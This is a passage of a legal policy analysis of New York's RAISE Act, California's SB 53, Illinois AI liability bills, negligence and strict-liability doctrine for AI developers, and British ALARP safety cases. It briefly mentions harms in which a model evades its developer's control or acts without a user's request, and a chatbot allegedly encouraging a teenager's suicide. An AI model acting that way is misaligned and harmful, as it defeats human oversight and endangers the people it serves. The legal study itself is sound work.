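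The federal pesticide statute, by contrast, defines the harm that regulators must prevent as an unreasonable risk "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide. Whether "unreasonable risk" accounts for cost therefore depends on the surrounding language in the statute.

Under all three statutes, an expert agency first judges whether a risk is unreasonable, and it must usually publish its reasons before a company has to change its product. New York's bill left that first judgment to the developer. The nearest federal parallel is a separate part of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires companies to tell the commission promptly when they learn that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Companies must make that judgment themselves, but the commission's regulations explain which factors matter, including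 the product's usefulness, the likelihood and severity of injury, and whether a safer design is available. A duty to judge unreasonable risk is therefore workable, but New York's bill did not provide the guidance that companies have under the federal act.

### Which reading a New York court might have borrowed

A New York judge would probably have weighed the risk against the benefits of deployment. When a legislature uses a common-law phrase without defining it, courts usually assume it meant the common-law concept, which in the Restatements includes the usefulness of the conduct. Congress had to expressly exclude cost from the finding of unreasonable risk for chemicals in 2016, and New York's legislature wrote no similar exclusion. Courts also tend to interpret penalties narrowly, which would have favored the reading easier on developers.

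New York's highest court had adopted much the same balance for defective products, and marketing a product is easy to compare with releasing an AI model. In *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about a circular saw, the court held that a design is defective if a reasonable person who knew of the danger would conclude that the product's usefulness did not outweigh the risk of marketing it in that form. Jurors consider the product's value to its user and the public, the likelihood of injury, and whether a safer design is possible at a reasonable price.

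Under the *Voss* test, courts assume that the manufacturer knew of the danger even if it did not. A court that borrowed this assumption could have found a developer in violation if somebody discovered an easy way around its model's safeguards months after release. But *Voss* concerns compensation for people whom a product has already injured. A court deciding whether to fine a developer before any injury would have had good reason to consider only what the developer could have known.

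The choice between balancing and a finding based on risk alone matters most for very useful models. Suppose a model has a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million a year,

and a popular model's benefits would easily exceed that. Under simple balancing, the developer could release it, provided that it had not omitted any safeguard worth its cost. A court that excluded the benefits would have to ask whether one in 10,000 is too high in itself. EPA has benchmarks for that question, such as an added lifetime cancer risk between one in a million and one in 10,000 for the general public, but nobody has agreed on a similar figure for AI.

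The ban was therefore probably less strict than it sounds. It would have prohibited releases whose dangers outweighed their benefits, so a developer with a valuable product could have justified a fairly substantial risk.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, did not campaign on the ban. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags and said it would require the largest companies to have a safety plan. The accompanying summary lists published protocols, incident reports and penalties, but not the ban on deployment. Its main argument is that many companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to, so a company under commercial pressure could cut corners. It also cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the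 cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

That argument justifies a duty to write a plan and follow it, which New York's amended law still contains. The argument for the ban itself is that a company can write an honest plan, follow it, find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. The sponsors said little about this in public, perhaps because requiring a safety plan was easier to defend.

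The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk, while legislators and voters would have little say as standards evolved. The attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable. But few companies want to be the test case for an undefined phrase, and a developer facing a threat to sue might have changed its plans without a ruling. The objection would have been much weaker if the bill had listed factors for judging risk or told an agency to issue guidance.

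Technology investors objected more broadly. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. The advertisement said the act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. The committee's leaders also argued that such laws would help China win the race for AI leadership.

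The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had some merit as an objection to the ban. A company generally releases a model nationwide, so a New York judge who found the risk unreasonable could have delayed the release for everyone. The complaint was a weaker objection to the duty to publish a plan, since one document could satisfy several states.

### Hochul's rewrite

Both houses had passed the bill by June 12, 2025, and Governor Hochul had until December 20 to sign or veto it. In December, Lapowsky reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Two people who had seen the proposal told Lapowsky that it went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. One of them saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because the largest developers already had the same duties in California.

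One source's "gut reaction" was that the political committee had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson said campaign donations do not affect government decisions. Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. None of this establishes why Hochul wanted the change.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. In New York, a governor can sign a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on a chapter amendment, a second statute that changes the first in the next session. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the agreed amendment took much of its text from California but kept several provisions that New York's legislators had wanted, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The maximum penalty for repeat violations was also higher than California's,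 although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage of the approval memo in which Hochul called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The passage mentions frameworks with standardized criteria to promote transparency, incident reports and a new state office, but not the removal of the ban. Legislators could have clarified the ban by defining unreasonable risk, for example with the Consumer Product Safety Commission's factors, but they deleted the phrase instead.

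The original act's ban on deployments that created an unreasonable risk may technically have been in force for about a week. The act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signature, which the law firm Alston & Bird gives as March 19, 2026. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment, which repealed the old text and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. In practice the ban never operated, since the legislature had already voted to repeal it and there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

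### Federal pressure

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed federal agencies to challenge laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and it created a task force to sue states. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the government to argue that disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that differing state rules burden interstate commerce. The firm also warned that the federal government might withhold funds from states that enforced their AI laws.

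An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to do that. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advised companies to keep complying with those laws until Congress or the courts acted.

Replacing the ban with California's text made New York's law more open to the First Amendment argument, because the amended law depends more heavily on compelled disclosure. It also weakened a possible claim about interstate commerce, because the ban could have stopped a product that a company wanted to sell everywhere. Even against the ban, that claim would have been difficult after 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from confined pigs despite its effects on farmers in other states.

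Matching California also weakened the political complaint about a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the negotiated law, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported, though OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard. Federal pressure may have made California's text more attractive to Hochul, but she has since publicly defied the White House. In September 2026, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* reported that Hochul had called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". The White House replied that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

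### Old and new text compared

The New York State Legislature repealed the whole of the original article and wrote a new one. The main differences are these:

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
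| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
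| Injunctions | Expressly available | No express provision |

Cooley also counts audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that the amendment removed. In fact, legislators had dropped both before the June vote.

The amended law defines harm more broadly than the original. Its casualty threshold is lower, and it covers disasters in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. But developers no longer have to keep the risk of such harm below any level. They have to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, as in California. Lapowsky notes that the text does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's safety tests. That is true unless the company's framework promises to withhold such a model.

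The switch from spending to revenue lets a well-funded company with few customers avoid the main duties, however powerful its model. Legislators also removed the provision on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", since the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models that way. Removing the provision changed less than the complaint suggests, because the original bill covered a distilled model only if its computing cost exceeded $5 million and its developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

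The amendments weakened incident reporting more. Under the original text, a developer had to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack would arguably have qualified. The amended law copies California's narrower definition, under which California officials decided that the hack did not have to be reported. New York gives developers less time to report than California does, but a developer there could also conclude that such an incident did not have to be reported.

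New York is stricter than California about incidents that do count. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days, and its rule applies only once the developer definitely knows of the incident, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A developer in New York therefore can't wait for an internal investigation to remove every doubt before reporting.

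New York also requires more detail in the framework itself. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed matter, while New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. Gounardes uses much the same words in the summary that Global Relay quotes. A statement that a company "takes outside assessment into account" might describe an approach, but a detailed description of how the company handles the matter would have to explain who does the assessments, when they take place and what happens if the assessors find a problem.

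The difference matters because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document". A developer whose framework is too vague may therefore violate New York's law even if it does everything it promised. Companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording could improve the documents that Californians read. As in California, however, a weak promise described in detail remains lawful.

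The legislature also copied California's finding about "due care", but the finding creates no duty. The amended law preserves duties under other laws, including negligence law. The attorney general may still be able to seek an injunction under a general New York statute against repeated illegal acts in business.

### The new office and its rules

The amended act created an office to run the system within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity and may try to take a similar lead on AI. California gave the equivalent job to its emergency services agency, which lacks comparable power to make rules.

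Large frontier developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must disclose their main owners, name contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The registration requirement is the amended act's only direct prohibition on deployment, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. An unregistered developer faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to anything it owes.

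The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026. DIGIT opened registration on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit had a leader but was still hiring.

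DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. It does not appear to have issued substantive rules by early December 2026. The most useful rule might define "in detail", for instance by requiring developers to state the test results that would lead them to withhold a model. DIGIT probably could not restore the ban by regulation, because the legislature deliberately repealed it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature.

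In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, citing recent incidents with AI systems. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whether or not they have released a product. State-licensed examiners would evaluate the developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

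The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. Such an order could have much the same effect as enforcing the ban that Hochul and the legislature removed. But without the ban, a developer would not violate a general prohibition by releasing a model that a court might later consider too dangerous.

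## Negligence suits under the transparency laws

People harmed by an AI model can still sue its developer for negligence, even if the developer has complied with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Those laws let a developer choose its own limits on catastrophic risk, but tort law requires reasonable care regardless of what the developer's framework says. Plaintiffs may even be able to use the framework as evidence against the developer.

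### What the statutes leave in place

Under section 1424 of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the act's duties add to those a developer already has under other laws, and people keep whatever rights and remedies they had before. Section 5(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a nearly identical provision. In California, the main duty this preserves is in section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

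Neither law gives private citizens a right to sue over a violation. New York's act expressly creates no such right, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. A resident of either state therefore can't collect damages just because a developer left a required topic out of its framework or filed an incident report late. But someone injured by a model can bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the violation as evidence.

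The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Defendants could already argue this, so the clause changes little. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, rules out one version of the argument. Ramakrishnan notes that it stops defendants from escaping civil liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

### How a framework could enter a lawsuit

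A plaintiff could first use the framework to show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that has published thresholds for biological weapons would struggle to convince a jury that such a use was unforeseeable. However, a general acknowledgment of the danger is weaker evidence than a test result showing that a particular safeguard fails. Plaintiffs would look for those results in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. They could also request unredacted versions of the company's published documents. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption does not by itself protect a company's own files from discovery.

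Frameworks are also evidence of industry practice. Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". A plaintiff could cite that finding against a company that never wrote a framework, even if its revenue is too low for the law to require one. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry legal force in negligence suits. This slightly overstates their effect, since a jury can consider such a standard and reject it. But a developer that says in its framework that it follows the federal standard will find it harder to argue that the standard is irrelevant.

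The most damaging use would be to show that the company had broken a promise. Suppose a company promised to run a test before every release, skipped it, and released a model with a defect that the test would have found. The plaintiff could point out that the company itself had considered the test a worthwhile precaution.

In New York, the company could cite *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), in which the state's highest court said that breaking an internal company rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. This approach is sensible because companies would otherwise have an incentive to set themselves low standards. A plaintiff would reply that a frontier AI framework is no longer just an internal rule, because the statute orders the company to comply with it. That reply seems strong, but courts have not yet settled the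 point.

### Breaking the law and complying with it

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaching a statute is in some cases enough to establish carelessness. In the classic case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was itself negligent, unless the driver had an excuse. The legislature had already decided what care required, so the jury could not decide otherwise. The missing lights still had to have caused the collision.

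In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. The presumption applies only if the violation caused the injury, the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it was designed to protect.

Negligence per se suits traffic rules better than transparency laws. A late incident report can't have caused the incident it describes, although it might have contributed to a later one. A plaintiff would have a stronger claim against a developer that left out a safeguard promised in its framework. The developer would object that the legislature never decided that the safeguard was necessary, and the plaintiff would answer that the legislature did require companies to keep their promises. Some courts also refuse to apply the doctrine where legislators withheld a private right to sue, since it could let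 plaintiffs bring much the same claim as a negligence suit. Plaintiffs there could still offer the breach as ordinary evidence of negligence.

Complying with a transparency law helps a defendant less than violating it would hurt. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, compliance with a statute is evidence of care but does not prevent a jury from finding negligence, because statutes usually set minimum requirements. That reasoning applies especially to SB 53, which does not require any particular safeguard. Even if a developer kept every promise in a weak framework, a jury could conclude that no reasonable company would have released the model after seeing its test results.

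### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan observes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Many scholars would prefer to replace it, but most of their proposals predate general-purpose models. Self-driving car software can do harm in a fairly limited number of ways, whereas a general-purpose model can teach programming, advise patients and carry out plans on its own, so its developer can't easily foresee every misuse or insure against it.

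This makes general strict liability a poor fit. In one of the article's examples, a model teaches a beginner to code so well that the student can break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. Under general strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay, although it only provided a good teacher. Developers earn only part of the value their models create, so making them bear all the costs would discourage useful services.

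The liability standard would also affect individual answers. If a developer were liable whenever someone used its model's information about safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves, it would have a reason to make the model refuse everyone who asked. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if giving the information was unjustified.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, in some cases without proof of fault. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan argues that even if AI models are products, the doctrine would not cover harm from models that a company uses only in-house, from stolen model weights or from many open releases, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. It also focuses jurors on the finished product and consumers' interests, but in a catastrophe the main failure might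 lie in the company's procedures, and most victims might never have used the model.

Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so if a company's carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them.

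A second proposal would reduce the evidence a plaintiff needs. An injured person may have to pay experts to work out what a developer did wrong, which makes suing more expensive and lowers the value of a settlement. Under what the article calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff could get to a jury without other evidence of carelessness by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates society's clear safety expectations, or that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions.

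In the milder version, jurors could infer carelessness but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care, which would bring American law closer to the burden of proof on British employers. Either version would help victims of a model that acts on its own more than victims of misuse, because a model that gives accurate laboratory advice to a terrorist posing as a researcher may be working as its developer intended.

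Victims of misuse may also face a dispute over duty, which is rarely an obstacle in other cases of physical injury. Judges sometimes rule that a company owes no duty to protect strangers from its customers. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that buyers have driver's licenses. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. An AI developer would cite that case. The victims would reply that a developer running a model on its own servers can monitor and restrict its use, whereas a gun manufacturer can't do so after a sale. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty.

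### Lawsuits and the incentive to investigate

Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating risks for fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs. This would be a particular problem for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which rely on developers to find dangers and publicly summarize them but leave each developer to decide how hard to look.

Failing to look for a danger can itself be careless, so a company that skips a test its rivals all run gains little by pleading ignorance. This argument is weaker for research that nobody else has thought of, because a developer that doesn't do it looks no worse than its competitors. Strict liability would remove some of the incentive to avoid such research, since a plaintiff would no longer need evidence that the developer knew of the danger. But a developer might still avoid creating evidence that its model caused the harm.

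### What courts have ruled so far

The main early ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her negligence claim and also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Ramakrishnan treats the decision as early evidence that plaintiffs will be able to reach a jury when a model's behavior is bad enough.

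The judge decided only that the mother's allegations could support liability if she proved them. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care. The case concerned one death, as do many of the later complaints against OpenAI, and a court could treat a mass-casualty attack by a third party quite differently.

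### Why catastrophes are harder

Causation is likely to be the first problem. In the earlier example of a terrorist whose pathogen kills 200 people, the families would have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack. The terrorist may be dead, may have used several models, and may have run an open-weight model at home, leaving the developer no records. The developer would argue that a competitor's model would have helped just as much. That argument becomes stronger for each company as more companies release dangerous models, even though the total danger is growing.

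A company may also be unable to pay. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, twice the annual revenue at which the law classifies a developer as large. Damage on that scale could bankrupt a developer with that revenue and leave the victims with a fraction of their losses.

Lawsuits are also slow. *Garcia* took more than a year to settle, without a trial, and a developer can replace its leading model several times in that period. A judgment about an old model may be of little help in determining whether its successor's safeguards are adequate. The prospect of damages can influence a company only if its managers expect it to still be in business and able to pay when the judgment arrives.

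### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts can deal with the problem of bankruptcy by making tort law harsher. Weil wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI, and punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Weil's reason for strict liability is that a developer can take every precaution a court would think reasonable and still leave a serious risk, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Strict liability would shift that remaining risk to the developer from the public, which bears it under negligence, and so give the developer a reason to look for better precautions or delay a release.

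The reason for punitive damages is that a company can't pay for the worst disasters. An essay in Noema argues that courts should therefore hold developers liable for creating uninsurable risks, and should do so when a smaller accident reveals that a system is dangerous. Take the earlier example of a developer worth $1 billion whose model has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The developer could never pay $9 billion of that loss, so the expected harm for which it escapes liability is

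0.005 × $9 billion = $45 million a year.

Now suppose that the model also has a 10% yearly chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind. To make the developer bear the missing $45 million in expectation, a court would have to add punitive damages of

$45 million ÷ 0.10 = $450 million

whenever the smaller accident occurred. The developer could afford that, and it would pay before the disaster instead of after it.

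Such an award would face considerable legal obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of damage, the $450 million award in this example would be 45 times that amount. The court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, which would include the potential victims of a disaster that has not happened. The award also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If the true chance of disaster were ten times lower, the right award would be $45 million.

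Weil answers the objection about lost benefits by arguing that governments should subsidize beneficial AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for making its model refuse a particular request. A subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to manage that soon.

This reply is convincing for medical advice and programming lessons. It is weaker against a narrow form of strict liability that covers only capabilities such as designing new pathogens, which Ramakrishnan agrees could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous. The objection to that narrow form is mainly doctrinal. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users, though a legislature could change that rule. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling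 AI Liability*, argue that different uses and harms call for different rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability. On that approach, a state could adopt strict liability for a few mass-casualty risks and keep negligence for everything else.

### Ball's case for private oversight

The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to letting juries decide, after something has gone wrong, whether a developer made the right technical choices. How readily a model should refuse questions about viruses, for example, involves a trade-off between researchers who need answers and criminals who might misuse them, but the jury sees only the victim. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises a similar concern about judges, who could steer AI development in unintended ways without understanding the technology. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional,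 does grant that supporters of liability "have a point" in hoping that it will make companies compete on safety.

Ball would instead have the government authorize and supervise private organizations that set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model. Developers would know the standard before releasing a model, and specialists could revise it as the technology changed.

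Juries already judge surgeons and engineers with the help of expert witnesses, so technical difficulty alone is not a good reason to exclude juries. Ball's argument about timing is stronger, because a verdict years later gives a developer little guidance today. But the protection would cover misuse, including the bioterrorism that legislators feared most. Victims would rely on the certifiers to be strict, even though certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient.

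### Liability bills in California and Illinois

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a version of this idea. Under the bill's March 2025 text, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

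The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the defense would also protect companies that used a certified model carelessly. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can sue neither the company nor the developer. Consumer lawyers added that a company could already tell a jury that it had met a good standard, so it needed immunity only when the standard was bad. McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of due care that plaintiffs could rebut with evidence.

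Even the presumption was gone when Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating expert AI auditors by 2028. Developers do not have to hire them. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts already treat compliance with industry standards much the same way. SB 1047 would have given similar weight to the quality of a developer's protocol.

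Illinois's SB 3444 went further than Ball's proposal. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, a developer would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and safeguards, and no outsider had to certify it. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of the results.

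Oddly, the shield covered only critical harms. If a developer's carelessness had helped someone kill 20 people with a chemical weapon, every victim's family could have sued for negligence, but the shield would have blocked their claims if 100 people had died. Very large claims give a company the strongest reason to prevent a catastrophe, though supporters could argue that only claims of that size threaten its survival.

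OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who said that 90% of the people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as Wisor described it did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll reflects views on immunity in general more than views on SB 3444. The bill never left committee in the spring session, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

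A competing bill, SB 3502, would have set rules for product liability suits against AI developers, including suits over defective design. It went to the subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18, the same day as SB 3444, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026). SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois adopted, takes neither approach. It requires outside audits, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

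## Why American bills did not adopt the ALARP duty

The committee analyses, sponsors' statements and lobbying letters on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no known mention of ALARP or of a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable". As far as the record shows, nobody proposed the British duty, so legislators did not reject it.

Americans have debated the ALARP duty twice in other industries, after an oil spill in 2010 and a refinery fire in 2012. Those debates suggest several reasons why the AI bills omit it. None of the reasons is documented, but each can be tested against what legislators did.

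### Oil rigs after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A presidential commission recommended in January 2011 that the United States adopt something like the "safety case" used in the North Sea. In a safety case, an operator identifies the major hazards of a particular installation, explains how it will control them and argues that the controls are good enough. Under HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, the regulator had to accept this document before an installation could operate. The operator's controls had to meet the ALARP standard, and the operator used the safety case to show that they did.

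In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a safety case with each new application for an offshore drilling lease, but the bill never became law.

The law professor Rena Steinzor opposed the idea in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), arguing that British regulators tolerated more risk than American law allows, kept the safety cases secret and relied on inspectors that the United States did not have. The abstract states that British rules do not require operators to spend more than $1.5 million per life saved, but the body gives the limit first as six times £1 million and later as £1 million, which was then worth about $1.58 million.

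The British guidance that Steinzor cites supports the higher figure. HSE valued a life at £1 million, but an operator could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Offshore companies therefore typically multiplied the value of a life by six, and HSE considered the resulting £6 million the minimum for any cost-benefit analysis in the industry. At Steinzor's exchange rate, that was

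6 × $1.58 million = $9.48 million.

Steinzor compared the £1 million figure with the $8.8 million that the Environmental Protection Agency was using as the value of a life, and concluded that the British limit was 5.5 times lower. With the multiplier included, the British limit was slightly higher than the American figure. The American figure measures a benefit, while the British one limits how much a company must spend, so the comparison does not show that British regulators demanded less.

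Steinzor's argument about the maximum risk to workers was stronger. According to the same guidance, the offshore industry typically treated a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of death as the most a worker should face. Over a 45-year career, that adds up to a chance of about 4.4%. In 1980, by contrast, the US Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor could be significant enough to regulate. However, operators whose risk was below the British limit still had to take every reasonably practicable precaution, so Steinzor's abstract is wrong to treat that limit as the level of protection they had to provide.

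The objection about secrecy was that only the company, its consultants, the regulator and occasionally a workers' representative could read a whole safety case. American pollution permits, by contrast, are public. Steinzor wanted insurers, investors and campaign groups also to be able to check compliance documents. This criticism of British practice is sound, but it is not an argument against ALARP itself, because a legislature could adopt the standard and also require companies to publish their reasoning.

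The shortage of inspectors was harder to solve. The American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 installations in the Gulf of Mexico. A typical safety case for a medium-sized platform was 390 to 610 pages long, and Steinzor doubted that Congress would pay for enough people to review such documents and check them against conditions on the rigs.

Steinzor also questioned whether the British system worked. After inspecting 100 North Sea installations, HSE found the physical plant in poor condition at more than half of them. Ventilation systems meant to keep gas and smoke out of the workers' refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Steinzor proposed instead to require the best available fail-safe equipment, make compliance documents public, and bring serious civil and criminal cases against companies.

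### Hopkins's answer

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, defended the British ALARP approach in two papers written for American audiences. Critics said it let employers choose how much risk to impose on their workers. Hopkins replied that ALARP had largely come to mean following good industry practice, so an employer could not justify a lower standard by calculation alone.

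Hopkins also argued that a general duty gives a regulator leverage that detailed rules do not. In 2009, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, proposed $87 million in new fines against BP over its Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 people in 2005. One dispute was over whether old pressure-relief valves had to meet an American Petroleum Institute standard. BP said the standard was only a recommendation and that most American refineries did not meet it for existing valves. Under ALARP, BP would have had to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, so it would have gained little by arguing that no rule strictly applied.

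Hopkins (2012) says in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that a safety-case system needs five elements. The United States already had two, a framework for managing hazards and some participation by employees. It lacked a general duty to reduce risk, a requirement to persuade the regulator, and a competent, independent and adequately funded regulator. The British air force wrote and approved the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft without outside challenge, and the document missed the hazards that caused a Nimrod to crash in Afghanistan in 2006.

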